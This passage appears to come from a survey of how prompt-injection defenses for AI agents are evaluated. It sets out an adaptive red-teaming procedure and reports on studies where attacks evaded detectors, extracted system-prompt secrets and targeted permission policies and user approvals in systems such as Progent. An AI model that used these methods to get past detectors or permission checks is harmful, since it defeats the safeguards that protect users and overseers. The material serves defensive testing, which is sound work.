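2. Measure ordinary work with and without the defense, on tasks with checkable results. For a detector, fix the threshold first and then report both error rates.
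3. Run a fixed list of attacks. This is cheap, and a defense that fails here needs no further testing.
4. Replay attacks that worked on the undefended agent.
5. Search for new attacks with the defense switched on, covering later sessions if the agent has long-term memory. If there is a detector, reward the search for getting past it and for achieving the attacker's goal, since text that does only one of these is harmless.
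6. Give people the details of the defense and let them try to beat it.
7. Rerun the best attacks on requests that the search did not use, and report the success rate for one try and for several.

The assessor should read the successful attacks as well as count them. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against StruQ, it learned to repeat the target phrase until the model echoed it. These attacks scored highly but showed nothing about the defense.

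### Limits that do not depend on the model's judgment

All 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* rely on a model to recognize or resist hostile text. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the plan before the agent reads anything, because the study's attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That reason is evidence in CaMeL's favor, although the study did not test the system. The researchers add that such systems suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. They suggest testing these systems on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

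*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly, though in a chatbot with secrets in its system prompt rather than an agent. Each defense that relied on the model eventually leaked secrets when used alone. When the researchers combined these defenses, 5,000 attacks extracted minor details of the prompt but no secrets. A simple program that blocked replies containing text from the system prompt leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the scoring, like the filter, looked for exact matches, so a disguised secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak.

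When a defense sets fixed limits, an adaptive attacker should change targets. Against Progent, the attacker can target the calls a policy permits, the model that proposes new permissions and the user who approves them. A suitable test would use vague requests, such as paying a bill "like last month", and approval requests that look routine. Against the source labels that Piet and colleagues tested in the email assistant, the attacker should look for a tool or a route out that the developer forgot to list.

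In these studies, no outsiders have run such a test on Progent. Its developers ran their own adaptive attacks, and the one independent test mentioned earlier used a single handwritten template on a small model. PromptArmor and DataFilter have been tested against PISmith, but not in an agent. None of these studies tests SecPO, SecOPD, MiniScope, RobustRAG or the memory defenses from *Trojan Hippo*. SecPO is the most urgent to test, because developers can already download models trained with it, and its predecessor also looked secure until outsiders attacked it.
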